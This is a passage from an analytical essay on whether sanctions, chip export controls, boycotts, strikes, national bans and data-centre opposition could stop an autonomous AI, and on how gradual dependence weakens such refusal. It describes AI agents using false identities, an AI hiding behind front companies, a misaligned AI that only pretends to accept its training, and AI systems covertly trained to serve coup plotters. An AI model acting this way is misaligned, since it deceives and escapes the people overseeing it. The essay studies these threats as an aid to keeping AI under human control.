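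Partial success is also worth less against an AI. Sanctions that persuade a government to free half its political prisoners still help those prisoners, but an AI deprived of half its computers may carry on more slowly with the same aims. Sanctions have succeeded 46 per cent of the time against friends and 19 per cent of the time against adversaries, partly because friends have a relationship to protect, which an AI that expects people to delete it does not.

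### How far chip controls have held

American export controls are the largest existing attempt to withhold an input that AI needs. The United States uses them against China to preserve its own lead, but they cover the same goods that governments would have to keep from a dangerous AI.

Smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025 (*Chip Smuggling*, 2026). The high estimate is more than five times the low one, so even specialists know little about how much is getting through. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

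Court cases give some idea of how chip smuggling works. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* describes a network that put a false brand name on at least $160 million worth of chips. A much larger case involves about $2.5 billion of servers that the American company Super Micro sold to a firm in Bangkok, supposedly for data centres in Thailand. Prosecutors allege that the servers went to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports officials' complaint that Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer had far too little data-centre space for them. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans for growth in a friendly country are no reason for suspicion. Both arguments have some merit, but a seller who profits from each sale has little reason to scrutinise the customer.

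Chinese companies have also used American chips without importing them. They lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). An embargo on chips does little to hinder a customer who can rent them abroad, and an autonomous AI would probably rent most of its computing power.

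American policy has changed direction as well. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best. The Justice Department announced its case against the $160 million network the same day, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). Mahadik's *Jensen Huang controversy* reports that the US government takes a 25 per cent cut of the sales and that Nvidia's newest chips remain banned. By the end of May 2026, officials had approved the sale of about 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers.

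That is about three times Epoch AI's lowest estimate for all the smuggling up to the end of 2025. Approval doesn't guarantee delivery, because China's regulators have blocked H200 imports to protect the country's own chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that they made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules again. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials suspect smugglers of passing goods on to China. Data centres abroad must also identify the end users when they serve customers from certain countries.

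People pay smugglers for chips, which shows that the controls have made them harder to get. But the controls have been leaky and inconsistent, even though one government writes the rules and a few companies design nearly all the chips. An AI with a large stock of working chips could wait for years, so an embargo would have to survive several policy reversals like those of 2025 and 2026.

### Finding the AI behind a customer

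Officials who enforce chip controls know which country they want to keep the chips from, but an autonomous AI could hide behind a company, a paid intermediary or employees who think they work for an ordinary business. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in its tests had used false identities.

Banks and cloud companies already check their customers, but mainly to confirm that the person opening an account is real. An intermediary acting for an AI would pass that check. To detect the AI, the bank or cloud company would have to judge who is making the customer's decisions, which is difficult because many honest companies now let AI systems make some of theirs.

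Even a very accurate test would produce mostly false alarms if few customers were fronts for the AI. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, of whom 100 are fronts. Its test catches 99 per cent of the fronts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag 99 fronts and 9,999 innocent customers. If the company cuts off everyone flagged, about 99 per cent of them will have done nothing wrong, but investigating each one first gives the AI time to move.

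Large operations are harder to hide because they need buildings and electricity that inspectors can detect. The Bangkok firm's papers were apparently good enough to get it the servers, but anyone who compared the order with the number of data centres in Thailand could have seen the problem. Nvidia now says it will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool, which could show where chips are, but an inspector would still need to know what software they were running. Such monitoring would probably be better at keeping a hidden AI small than at finding it.

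### Legal limits on refusal

Suppliers can easily identify an AI that works openly through a lawful company, but they may break the law if they refuse together to deal with it. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and these often include group boycotts, in which competitors jointly refuse to serve someone. A cloud company can usually drop a customer on its own, but an assurance contract among the three largest cloud companies would expose them to prosecution and expensive lawsuits.

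Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that it had stopped its members from competing on price because cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept public safety as a justification. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. Courts don't automatically condemn every joint refusal, but a company's lawyers would probably advise against risking one during an emergency. Regulators are still interested in such cases. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission restricted the advertising group Omnicom from coordinating with others to keep advertisements away from publishers because of their politics.

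Consumers have much more freedom. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the American constitution protected a peaceful boycott of white-owned shops by Black residents of a Mississippi county. But the same year it ruled against dockworkers who had refused to unload Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. American law forbids secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one business to stop dealing with another, and the court made no exception for political protest.

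The same ban would apply to electricity workers who walked out to make their employer disconnect an AI company. The law protects workers who stop work because of abnormal danger at their own workplace, but a threat to the whole world might not count as such a danger.

A government can remove most of these obstacles by ordering firms to refuse, since a firm that obeys a lawful order isn't conspiring with its competitors. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can also arrange agreements among companies and give those companies a defence against antitrust claims. But officials would first have to be convinced of the danger, and voluntary boycotts are most useful when officials aren't convinced.

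The law can also hinder an international boycott. The United States penalises American companies that join a foreign government's boycott of a friendly country. If other governments boycotted a friendly country for hosting the AI, American firms might have to keep trading there until the US government changed its position.

### Falling behind a rival

A government that believes an AI is dangerous may still keep it running because a rival has one too. Suppose an AI disaster would cost each of two rival states 100. The chance of disaster is 30 per cent if both use such systems, 20 per cent if only one does, and zero if neither does. If one state abstains, the other gains a military and economic lead that is worth L to it and costs the abstainer the same amount. The first state's average payoffs are then as follows:

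| | The rival uses AI | The rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | −30 | L − 20 |
| Abstain | −20 − L | 0 |

If the lead is worth less than 10, a state does better to abstain even if its rival doesn't. Between 10 and 20, it does better to copy its rival. With a lead worth 15, for example, it should abstain only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to abstain too. Above 20, it does better to use AI whatever its rival does, although both states would be safer if neither used it.

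The remedy therefore depends on how valuable the lead is. Inspections may be enough if each state would abstain once it trusted the other to do the same, but the states also need penalties if each would cheat even on a partner that kept its word. Many governments seem to think the lead is very valuable, since the chip controls exist to protect one. The numbers also apply only if both states agree about the danger. A state that thinks the risk is exaggerated will see a rival's proposal to abstain as an attempt to slow it down.

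Rivals sometimes act together. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council imposed an almost total embargo within days, and nearly every country joined. The invasion was public, Iraq was clearly responsible, and the world's oil supply was under threat. Hufbauer and colleagues treat this cooperation as a rare exception, and even that coalition was breaking up by 1999. The damage an AI does may be much harder to see or trace, and some governments may be profiting from the AI.

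The few states that control the production of advanced chips could slow an AI's growth largely on their own. But shutting down a running AI would require the cooperation of every state where it has copies, including any that agreed to host it because the others had refused.

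## What past refusals of AI have achieved

Customers, workers and governments have all refused to deal with AI in some way, and several got part of what they wanted. Their targets were companies that make AI, or particular uses of it, and those companies had managers who could give in. Nobody has yet organised a boycott of an autonomous AI. These cases are therefore better evidence of how many people will join a refusal, and for how long, than of whether a refusal could deprive an AI of what it needs to run.

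### Customers who left ChatGPT

The largest consumer boycott of an AI product so far is QuitGPT, which urges people to cancel their subscriptions to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Dozens of left-leaning American teenagers and people in their twenties started it in late January 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fund supporting President Trump, and that US immigration officials were screening job applicants with a tool built on one of OpenAI's models.

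A month later OpenAI gave them a bigger grievance by announcing its own deal with the Pentagon, within hours after Anthropic's talks there failed. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for legal guarantees that it would not use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

The organisers' figures rose quickly. In early February they counted about 17,000 sign-ups, which TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* found hard to verify. Later that month they claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) reported that they claimed 1.5 million participants at the start of March, and within days they claimed 2.5 million. But KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) explains that the last figure included anyone who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using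 the app or shared news of the boycott on social media, so it could include people who had never used ChatGPT. *Raving Against the Machine*, a sympathetic newsletter essay, later put cancellations alone at more than four million, but no independent count supports this.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so even 2.5 million people would have been less than 0.3 per cent of them. If all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $150 million a quarter. That is under 3 per cent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which was about $5.7 billion, going by the growth rates in ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*. The real loss was almost certainly much smaller, because most people use ChatGPT without paying, and OpenAI saves the cost of answering their questions when they leave.

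A related campaign shows how weak such estimates can be. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor whose viral video had inspired QuitGPT's founders, runs Resist and Unsubscribe, which asks people to cancel subscriptions to several large technology companies. Its website displayed an estimate of $248 million in lost annual revenue. According to Fortune (2026), Galloway assumed that 5 per cent of the site's page views led to cancellations and that each cancellation cost the companies $30 a month. The estimate implies nearly 14 million page views and 690,000 cancellations, but nobody had counted the cancellations. If 0.5 per cent of page views led to cancellations, the loss would be about $25 million.

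Public figures don't show whether the boycott slowed ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by about the end of 2025, but was only getting close in late July 2026, according to *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* (Darth Sahara, 2026). It had already missed the target when the boycott began. Its revenue rose by 18 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, which was slow by its own standards. The boycott might have contributed to this, but so might competition from Anthropic, which was winning many business customers with its coding tools.

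Any effect had worn off by the autumn. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August and had 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up by nearly half in three months and almost triple that of a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to better models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts. In February OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, and by December it had over 100 million combined, IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) reports.

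In early March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the Pentagon deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added a clause against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycott deserves at most part of the credit for these changes, because some of OpenAI's own employees had also criticised the deal. The deal still went ahead. QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described worries about OpenAI's power and future ambitions. Such worries are much harder for a company to address than an objection to one contract.

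Many of those who left ChatGPT probably kept using AI. The organisers recommended Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude as replacements, according to Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026), and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Báo Gia Lai's *ChatGPT sắp tròn 4 năm ra mắt, Claude tăng tốc cạnh tranh* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that Claude's app had about 56 million monthly users by early June, roughly 640 per cent more than a year before. ChatGPT's app had over a billion. Claude was popular for other reasons too, but a boycott that sends customers to a competitor can only shrink the company it targets.

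Recommending a substitute was sensible because it made joining easy. Giving up AI altogether would be much harder. Stacker's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that someone can delete every chatbot and still use AI through search engines, email, maps and their bank.

### Strikes and what the contracts restrict

Workers have won more than customers have, mostly in trades where employers couldn't find replacements. About 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May 2023. Their demands included higher pay and limits on AI. The studios first answered the AI proposal by offering an annual meeting to discuss new technology. They accepted detailed rules on AI after 148 days, during which the actors had also gone on strike.

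Video-game performers went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI, after their union, SAG-AFTRA, had settled most other issues. A studio that has recorded an actor's voice can use software to produce new lines in that voice, and it can do something similar with recordings of an actor's movements. The strike lasted almost eleven months. During that time, the union let performers work for companies that accepted its AI terms, which put pressure on the rest, though some companies replaced striking actors or released games with silent characters.

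In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas with a three-day strike. They went back to work after a provisional deal on pay, but threatened to strike again in January over automation. President-elect Trump publicly took their side in December, and the employers settled a week before the deadline. Most of the machinery in dispute was remotely controlled or automatic cranes, which have little to do with chatbots, but the workers had the same fear of being replaced.

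| Contract | What employers may not do | What they may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television writers, 2023 | Treat AI text as a writer's work in order to cut credit or pay; make writers use AI; give them AI text without saying so | Generate a draft and pay a writer to rewrite it; let writers use AI if both agree |
| Video-game performers, 2025 | Create a digital copy of a performer without consent and payment | Use digital copies of performers who agree |
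| East and Gulf coast dockworkers, 2025 | Install fully automated equipment | Add partly automated cranes if they also protect or add jobs |

None of the three contracts bans AI. The writers' contract mainly removes the studios' financial reason to replace writers. If a studio generates a script with AI and hires a writer to fix it, the writer receives the pay and credit due for writing from scratch. The contract leaves open whether studios may train AI models on writers' scripts, and the union only reserved the right to object.

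Game performers went on strike and won a contract that lets them suspend, during any future strike, their consent to new material made with their digital copies. Without this right, a studio could have kept producing striking actors' lines, and the next strike would have had much less effect. People who work alongside AI in other industries could ask for something similar, such as a guarantee that their employer won't use AI to do strikers' jobs.

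The contracts cover only certain employers and tasks. A studio can commission work from people outside the union, and shipping companies can send some cargo through ports on other coasts. The contracts also expire. The writers' 2023 contract ran until May 2026, and the dockworkers' runs until September 2030, so the unions have to win the same restrictions again every few years, perhaps from employers who have become less dependent on them.

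In January 2026 Hyundai presented a factory version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Hyundai's South Korean union, which has about 40,000 members, replied that not one such robot would enter a workplace without its agreement. President Lee Jae-myung compared the technology to a huge cart that nobody could avoid, and urged workers to adapt. Hyundai plans to start using Atlas in 2028 at its factory in Georgia, in the United States, where the Korean union has no members. The union may be able to keep Atlas out of Korean factories while Hyundai learns to build cars with it elsewhere.

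Software engineers have refused to build particular AI systems. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and around a dozen resigned. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons and let the contract lapse the following year. The contract was small for a company of Google's size, and the company's best engineers were very hard to replace. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

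### The Pentagon's refusal to use Claude

QuitGPT grew because of a dispute in which Anthropic refused to supply the Pentagon with its models without the two guarantees, and the Pentagon refused to buy them on those terms. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The government then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

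The pressure did not make Anthropic give up its conditions. Government agencies provide less than 1 per cent of its revenue, according to the share prospectus described in Reuters' *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so losing every government customer would have cost it less than $170 million that quarter. Anthropic does warn in the prospectus that the dispute could cause material losses, because it may also scare off commercial customers. But the publicity brought Anthropic many new users, and it overtook OpenAI in sales that year.

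The Pentagon found another supplier almost at once, but it could not immediately stop using Claude, which it had publicly called a danger to national security. It kept using a government version after labelling the company a risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. War with Iran had begun within days of the dispute, which was a bad time to change software.

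Two courts have reached opposite results on designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk because they applied different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that a supplier's motives don't matter under that law. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could restrict what it did. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

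In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. Until it succeeds, contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in Pentagon work, report it, and remove it if told to.

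The ruling could make it riskier for suppliers to refuse to support an AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether the government could also label a cloud company a risk for threatening to cut off access over unpaid bills. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that threatened to disconnect an AI used by the armed forces might endanger its other government business, even if it had good grounds to think the AI unsafe.

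A less famous government order that June came much closer to stopping an AI. The US Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including those in the United States, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions. No consumer boycott has come close to having this effect. But the order worked because Anthropic controlled the computers and chose to comply, and an autonomous AI might prevent a company from doing either.

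### Countries that banned a chatbot

Italy's data-protection authority took action against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over its collection of personal data and its failure to check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April after making changes that satisfied the authority, according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*. OpenAI had to explain its use of data more clearly, let people object to it and ask users their age, which was a small burden compared with losing a country of almost 60 million people.

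The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied what happened when Italy's ban suddenly deprived programmers of an AI tool. They compared records from the code-sharing site GitHub for programmers in Italy and in other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways round the block and use of tools that hide a person's location rose at the same time, so many programmers had probably regained access instead of learning to work without the tool. This suggests that a national ban may disrupt work sharply but briefly, then lose force as people evade it.

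Several governments restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025. South Korea stopped new downloads in February over the handling of personal data, and allowed them again in April after DeepSeek made changes. Italy blocked the service, and Australia and Taiwan kept it off government devices. None of these measures could remove the model itself, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. A company in Seoul could run a copy on its own computers throughout the suspension.

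In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, after users used it to make sexual images of real women and children. The Philippines soon did the same. X, which was also under pressure from Britain and the European Union, restricted the editing of pictures of real people, and all three countries had restored access by early February. The three governments wanted the company to disable one harmful function, which it could do without giving up the chatbot.

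All these governments restricted access to their markets to get a product changed, and most let it return within weeks. Their citizens could use other chatbots in the meantime. A government trying to stop an AI completely would have no reason to end the ban, so it would have to keep preventing people from evading it for years.

### Communities that refuse data centres

Opponents of data centres withhold land, water and electricity, which AI companies can't replace with software. Residents usually object to noise, higher electricity bills or the use of water, and few of them are trying to stop AI. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted about $98 billion worth of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Roughly three-quarters of that amount was delayed rather than blocked.

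A company that one town turns down can often build nearby. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a huge data centre. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer switched to air cooling, which needs far less water, so it could do without the city's supply and continue the project outside the city limits. State regulators approved the project's electricity supply that December.

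When one country refuses data centres, companies can build them in another. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they were using so much electricity, and allowed a limited number again from 2022. Many of the data centres that companies might have built there went up across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, now one of the largest data-centre markets in Asia. The pause protected Singapore's electricity supply but probably had little effect on how much computing power the region built.

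In Ireland, pressure on the grid was a bigger concern than leakage. From about 2021 the national grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin. Those already connected continued to grow, and data centres used 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced the informal halt with rules requiring new sites to provide enough generating or storage capacity to match their demand. Data centres that can power themselves put less strain on the grid but are also harder to shut down.

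American states have struggled to go further than towns in restricting data centres, partly because support for a general ban is easiest to lose in the places that would gain money from them. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large new data centres, which would have been the first statewide ban. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay, a town that had lost many jobs when the mill closed.

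Texas has concentrated on control over electricity. A 2025 law requires very large new users, those drawing 75 megawatts or more, to install equipment that lets the grid operator have them disconnected in an emergency. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, so officials couldn't simply use it against an AI they thought dangerous. But it gives Texas a practical way to cut power to a data centre that is already running, which a ban on construction can't provide.

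### When companies give in

Most corporate boycotts fail. Monroe Friedman, a psychologist, examined 90 American boycotts from the 1970s and found that about 27 per cent wholly or partly achieved their aims. The sociologist Brayden King later studied boycotts of large companies that American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of press coverage, and when their sales or reputation had already been declining. King concluded that coverage matters more than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying, because managers give in largely to protect the company's image.

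Boycotts often barely change sales. In 2020, after the head of the food company Goya praised President Trump, critics called for a boycott and Trump's supporters urged people to buy more. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by about 22 per cent for two weeks and were back to normal within three. Bud Light was a rare exception. It lost more than a quarter of its American sales for months in 2023, after conservatives objected to its promotion with a transgender influencer. Drinkers could switch to an almost identical beer at the same price without drinking less, and their friends could see what they were drinking.

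OpenAI fitted King's description quite well in early 2026. It was getting plenty of bad press, its growth had slowed, and customers had good alternatives. Dana Fisher, a sociologist at American University, told MIT Technology Review that a small wave of cancellations rarely changes a company's behaviour, but that enough of them can put pressure on it. QuitGPT obtained one extra clause in a contract, which is roughly what one would expect, based on this research, from a boycott that got a lot of publicity but had little effect on revenue.

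This should discourage anyone who hopes to use the same methods on an autonomous AI. Such an AI has no managers to embarrass, so a boycott could put pressure on it only through material losses, which have usually been the weakest part of consumer boycotts.

In the refusals that worked, the target stood to lose less by conceding than by holding out. Studios could accept the writers' rules and still make films, and X could disable one kind of image editing and keep Grok. The Pentagon failed with Anthropic partly because it wanted the company to abandon a principle on which it had publicly staked its reputation, while threatening less than 1% of its revenue. A demand to shut down permanently would be the hardest to meet.

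Refusals also achieved more when the refusers were hard to replace. Who refused mattered more than how many did, as the theory of participation thresholds predicts. Striking writers and dockworkers could stop nearly all of an employer's work, and their unions could pay some of them through a strike and punish those who broke it. QuitGPT could not check whether anyone had cancelled, and OpenAI was gaining new users far faster than the boycott could remove them.

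Almost none of these victories reduced the use of AI overall. Writers are still allowed to use it, Italians went back to ChatGPT, and the Pentagon replaced Claude with a competitor's models. People found it much easier to refuse one supplier, or one use, than to do without AI. The refusals also varied greatly in speed. The game performers took almost eleven months to win their rules, and the writers nearly five, while Italy and the US Department of Commerce each got a service switched off within days by ordering a company that was willing to comply.

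## How gradual integration weakens refusal

Film writers won their strike in 2023 because the studios couldn't make films without them and most writers could manage without the studios for five months. Gradual integration erodes both advantages. As AI takes over more of the work, it can operate with less human labor, while more people come to depend on it. The change also comes in small steps, so refusing may never seem urgent.

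### Steps too small to resist

A hospital might start by letting an AI book appointments. A year later the AI also reads scans, then suggests doses, and eventually decides how many nurses each ward needs. Staff who would have walked out over the whole plan may accept each part because the last one went well and the new one saves them time.

Gradual integration also spreads objections over time. A sudden takeover would anger all the staff on the same day. Suppose instead that the AI is introduced in ten steps, each of which angers a different tenth of the staff, who get used to it before the next step. Everyone eventually objects to something, but never more than a tenth of them at once. Workers who will strike only after a quarter of their colleagues have joined, like the more cautious people in Granovetter's crowds, therefore never strike.

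Many steps in the gradual integration of AI don't harm anyone who could protest. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small and medium-sized businesses were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. Someone who would have got the job can't tell that it went to an AI, and has no colleagues there to strike with.

Growing wealth could make the change even harder to notice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe an economy in which people become richer but have less and less influence over what it produces. In their simplified model of automation, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. A strike could achieve the most while wages are still rising, but workers would then have the least to complain about. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead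 Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, where people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, discusses a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many moderate harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until society collapses. Kasirzadeh compares the public to a frog in slowly heated water. Real frogs jump out, and Jedlička thinks people would too. He complains that in such scenarios every reaction makes the danger worse and nobody organises to stop it.

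His criticism is fair, and the strikes and boycotts of the past few years support it. But people can object to AI in general and still miss the moment when refusing a particular system would have been easy. They would also have to keep objecting as the system became more useful to them.

### The rising cost of going without AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could lead to more dependence. AI systems begin by writing emails and handling paperwork, then run projects and whole departments, and finally manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. Once some firms work at the speed of AI, others need it to keep up. For example, a clerk taking orders by telephone can't keep up with customers whose AI systems change their orders every few minutes.

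Hendrycks and colleagues expect that people will eventually be unable to remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. They compare AI to a power grid, which a country can't switch off without immense harm. They also argue that a government that gave up military AI while its rivals kept it would leave itself vulnerable.

People who stop using an AI lose its service and have to restore whatever it replaced. Restoring it may be much harder to bear than losing the service, because a hospital can disconnect an AI in a minute but needs years to train a radiologist.

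The people who could replace AI may disappear before it has taken over the job. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to read scans in ten years, fewer of them will train as radiologists today, and hospitals will be less willing to pay for their training. The resulting shortage becomes a reason to introduce AI sooner. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns of a similar problem in software. Senior programmers learn their trade in junior jobs, so a company that gives all its junior work to AI may later have nobody able to check what the AI produces.

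Restoring a lost skill can be slow, even for a rich government that badly wants it back. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly everyone who understood the process had retired or left. Making the material again took years and tens of millions of dollars.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain how dependence could grow, but they don't estimate how fast. Their comparison with a power grid gives some reason for hope, because hospitals rely on electricity but still keep generators. Hospitals could also keep trained staff and paper records in case they had to disconnect an AI. But those precautions cost money every year, and a hospital that never needs them will look wasteful compared with one that doesn't take them.

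Dependence also protects an AI only from the people who depend on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* mainly proposes that rival states deter each other from seizing dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. So even if a country couldn't bear to disconnect its own AI, a rival might be willing to do it by force.

### Fewer people left to refuse

People deliberately influence an economy by striking, boycotting, choosing one employer over another or buying from companies they approve of. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains why AI labour would weaken all of these. Unions lose bargaining power when employers have an alternative to human workers. An industry that most people are ashamed to work for can use AI systems instead. Google would have had less reason to listen to the engineers who objected to Project Maven if AI had been writing most of its code.

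Customers lose influence as their share of spending falls. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. If households buy 70 of every 100 things sold and a tenth of them stop buying, sellers lose 7 sales. In a hypothetical economy where businesses run by AI do most of the buying and households buy only 20 of every 100 things, sellers would lose only 2 sales from the same boycott. People with smaller incomes would also find it harder to join, because they would have less freedom to choose a more expensive product on principle.

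Kulveit and colleagues think people exert even more influence without intending to. Farmers, hauliers and cafés supply coffee because people have wages to spend on it, without anyone having to campaign for it. If most income no longer went to workers, businesses would have less reason to produce what workers need. A boycott by ordinary people might then withdraw customers that few companies were still trying to attract.

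Workers can lose the power to refuse while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with AI alone. A member of such a team may still sign documents and attend meetings. But if the AI does most of the thinking, that person is as easy to replace as the workers with earpieces whom Timothy B. Lee imagines, and a strike will hardly slow the work.

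Employers may also start by automating the jobs that give workers the most power, especially after losing a strike. If so, people's ability to stop an AI could fall much faster than the total number of jobs.

### Rulers who no longer need the public

Governments also rely on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff public offices. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this is a large part of why governments pay attention to what people want. It gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which can listen to their citizens less because they don't depend heavily on taxing them. These states use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Taxes on AI profits could have a similar effect.

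Such taxes could also pay for a basic income when workers lose their jobs. This would relieve poverty, but people would depend on the state, and the state would depend on AI. Someone living on that income has no job to strike from, and by boycotting AI they would be boycotting the source of their own income. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the state would have gained leverage over the citizens who had hoped to use it to protect themselves.

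Armed force has also depended on people's cooperation. In March 1920 troops seized Berlin and declared the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and about 12 million workers went on strike, and he gave up after four days.

People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could remove this need by doing the work of both. A head of state might order the armed forces to use AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company might secretly train its systems to serve him, even after a government buys them. Or a small group might keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan a coup.

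Coups that people carry out with AI require the AI systems to obey them. They matter to a boycott because the public may have to defy a government that wants to keep an AI running. If power workers had disconnected a data centre in 1920s Germany, they would have had to fear human soldiers, some of whom might have sympathised with them. An army of machines could guard the site without the risk that the guards would side with the workers.

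Davidson and his co-authors suggest training AI systems not to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties and sharing access to them among several institutions. If this worked, these systems would refuse unlawful orders, as some soldiers have done. These measures would do little against a misaligned AI that only pretended to accept its training. Armies still consist mostly of people, so this part of the argument applies to a later stage of integration than the loss of office jobs.

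### A timing illustration

The balance could change quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80 per cent of an AI's inputs can at first come only from people, and that 10 per cent of human income depends on the AI. If the first share falls by 10 percentage points a year and the second rises by 10, the second will exceed the first within four years.

| Year | AI inputs that only people can supply | Human income that depends on the AI |
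|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 45% | 45% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
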